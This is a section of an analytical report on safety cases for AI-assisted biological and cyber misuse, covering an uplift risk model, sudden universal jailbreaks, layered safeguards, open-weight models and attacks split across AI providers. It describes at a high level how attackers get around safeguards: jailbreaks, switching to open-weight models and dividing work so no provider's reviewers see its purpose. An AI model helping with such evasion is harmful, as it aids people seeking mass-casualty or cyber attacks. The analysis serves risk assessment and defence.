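### Which inputs are measured

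| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year ($a$) | Expert judgement |
| Damage per success ($D$) | Expert judgement |
| How long attackers persist ($f_T$) | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success without the assistant ($p_{\text{none}}$) | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success with an unrestricted assistant ($p_{\text{pre}}$) | Expert judgement, using tests of the model's abilities |
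| Requests per day ($Q$) | Expert judgement, using the same tests |
| Time spent evading safeguards ($E$) | Red-team measurements, adjusted and extrapolated |

Only the last input comes mainly from testing the safeguards. Trials with novices can inform the two inputs above it, but even the largest laboratory trial gave a very imprecise result. The first four inputs are close to guesses because large-scale attacks by novices are too rare to provide useful statistics.

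The model also rests on six simplifying assumptions. Clymer and colleagues say that some are false, but that a developer can make them all conservative. The hardest to defend is that an assistant changes risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. The model holds the number of attempts fixed, so it leaves out people who would never have tried without AI.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think it is generally better than no model. They warn that a developer who chooses a very cautious value for every input risks raising false alarms. The model seems most useful for comparing sets of safeguards, because some of the worst guesses cancel out. It gives much weaker support to a claim that the risk is below a particular number.

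### When a safeguard suddenly fails

The developer in the example promises to deal with any predicted breach of the threshold within one month, by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated many attempts with random starting dates. In the simulation, a universal jailbreak appeared on a chosen day, and from then on the assistant behaved as if it had no safeguards.

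With the paper's example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold. It rose gradually because novices who were partway through a project still had a lot of work to do, even with the assistant's full help. A one-month response would therefore leave two months to spare. The one-month response time is an arbitrary stand-in and the three months depend on the settings, so neither number describes a real product.

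The margin disappears when an attack takes hours, as the ShinyHunters cloud takeover did. Clymer and colleagues leave fast threats as an open question. They also say their kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm, or when there are too many routes to harm for any set of test requests to represent.

### When one route avoids every layer

It is tempting to add up layers of safeguards by multiplying their failure rates. As an invented example, suppose that three layers each miss 10% of attempts. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is $0.1^3$, or 0.1%. Now suppose that 5% of attempts take a route that avoids all three. The total becomes

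$$0.05 + 0.95\times 0.001 \approx 0.051$$

or about 5.1%, roughly 50 times as much. Nearly all of it comes from the route around the layers, so work on the layers themselves hardly matters.

| Situation | Attempts that get through |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers, no way around them | 0.1% |
| 5% of attempts avoid all three | 5.1% |
| The same, but one layer now misses 1% instead of 10% | 5.0% |
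| The same as the second row, but with one layer removed | 6.0% |
| Only 2.5% of attempts avoid all three | 2.6% |
| 5% avoid two layers but still meet the third | 0.6% |

Making one layer ten times better lowers the total by less than 0.1 percentage points, whereas halving the number of attempts that avoid the layers halves the total. Adding a check that those attempts can't avoid would lower it further, which is the quantitative case for screening DNA orders regardless of which model the customer used.

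The safety case handles some shared failures well. Its red team attacks the refusal training and the classifiers together, so a trick that defeats both shortens the time the red team spends. Multiplying results from separate tests of each layer would miss this. But the testers have to get their answers from the assistant under test, while a real attacker can go elsewhere. Better safeguards on one assistant give attackers more reason to leave it, so the share who go elsewhere isn't fixed.

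### Open-weight models a few months behind

An attacker can always avoid a provider's safeguards by downloading a capable open-weight model. How much this helps depends on how far open models trail closed ones.

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of several cybersecurity tests into one index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that the best open-weight model in the comparison, GLM-5.3, scored about as high as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. Its score was 160, according to Epoch's October newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and Claude Mythos Preview 165 in April, and the best closed models had since reached 171. Some scores rest on only a few tests. The comparison also came out before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that still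 solved 81% of the company's exploit-writing tasks after Moonshot had filtered its training data.

General ability seems to spread faster. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on an index from Artificial Analysis. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, it matched a score that a public closed model had first reached 64 days earlier. It was still the best open model on 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Because the gap grows each day until someone releases a better open model, it depends heavily on the date of the comparison. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found that the gap in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026.

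The tests and dates differ, so these figures do not prove that open models are further behind on hacking than on other work. They also measure the lag from a closed model's public release, and Raschka notes that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. None of the estimates covers biology, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results.

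AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the strongest closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. This helps only if defenders finish their work in time. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Jaeho Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the update, for six releases at roughly $1,000 per release.

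Open-weight models also create a problem for the safety case. Suppose that, in the earlier example, an open model began to offer the same help as the unrestricted assistant. The expected number of successful attacks without the developer's assistant would rise from 0.028 to 0.144 a year. Attackers would have no reason to struggle with the safeguarded assistant, so its uplift would fall to about zero. The developer could then correctly show that its product added almost no risk, even though there would be five times as many successful attacks. Uplift measures only what one product adds, so a government that cares about the total needs to look at $R$ as well as $U$.

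### Work divided among providers

An attacker can also divide a project among several AI companies. Each company's safeguards still operate, but no company sees the whole project. Suppose a reviewer has to see half of a project's requests to recognise its purpose. If three companies each receive a third, none of their reviewers will recognise the purpose.

No published study appears to have measured how much this reduces detection. The nearest evidence comes from two studies by Brown and colleagues, one on divided questions and one on attacks spread over many accounts, but neither tested detection across providers. The virologists' platform used models from more than one company, but the purpose was to get around refusals and perhaps not to hide the nature of the work.

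The same problem arises with DNA orders. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, says that without measures such as detecting split orders, attackers can exploit weak suppliers.

Companies could address this by sharing what they notice. Anthropic has warned other developers after its own investigations, but a project split across companies may never look suspicious enough for any of them to investigate. Detecting it would require companies to pool weaker signs, most of which concern innocent people.

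False positives at different companies can coincide, just as failures can. A vaccine researcher, for example, would probably set off every company's biology classifier. The share of honest users flagged by two companies could therefore exceed the 1 in 10,000 expected if each company wrongly flagged 1% of them at random. Companies would also need to confirm that two accounts belong to the same person, and to protect confidential research while comparing records.

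### Lone attackers and states

RAND's August 2026 report RRA4999-1 extends the idea of pooling to AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies. It covers only biological attacks at least about ten times as severe as the COVID-19 pandemic, and concentrates on preventing a release. Owens names Steph Guerra as the lead author. The analysis circulated in October through ScholarPeer's summary, *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026).

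The RAND team sorted possible attackers into six profiles, from an individual or small group with few resources to a state with AI and biology research close to America's. It found a trade-off between blocking attackers and deterring them. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone person with little training. A state programme is hard to block because it has its own experts and laboratories, but the threat of retaliation can deter a government. Ideologically driven groups are often fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter. The report's nine measures therefore include deterrence, early detection of misuse, and controls on information and materials. RAND also counts public health preparedness as deterrence, presumably because attackers are less likely to attempt an attack that would achieve less.

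This exposes a limit in the 2025 safety case, which adds up the risk from novices only. One of its main claims is that the assistant can't raise the risk above the threshold in any other way. Anthropic no longer rules out that its recent models could meaningfully help experts, so a safety case for one of them would need a second calculation for experts. Safeguards that double the time an attempt takes might make a novice give up, but a state could assign more staff.

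The RAND analysts also think AI may lower the motivational barriers that keep most people away from biological weapons, as well as the technical ones. If so, the number of attempts would rise as models improve, and a safety case that assumes a fixed number would underestimate the risk.

Guerra told Owens that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", but there may not be much time to prepare. The report estimates that its most difficult measures would take more than four years to build, and that several would be weaker if the United States acted alone. If open-weight models follow closed ones in biology about as quickly as they have in hacking, safeguards on hosted models will provide protection for only a small part of those four years.
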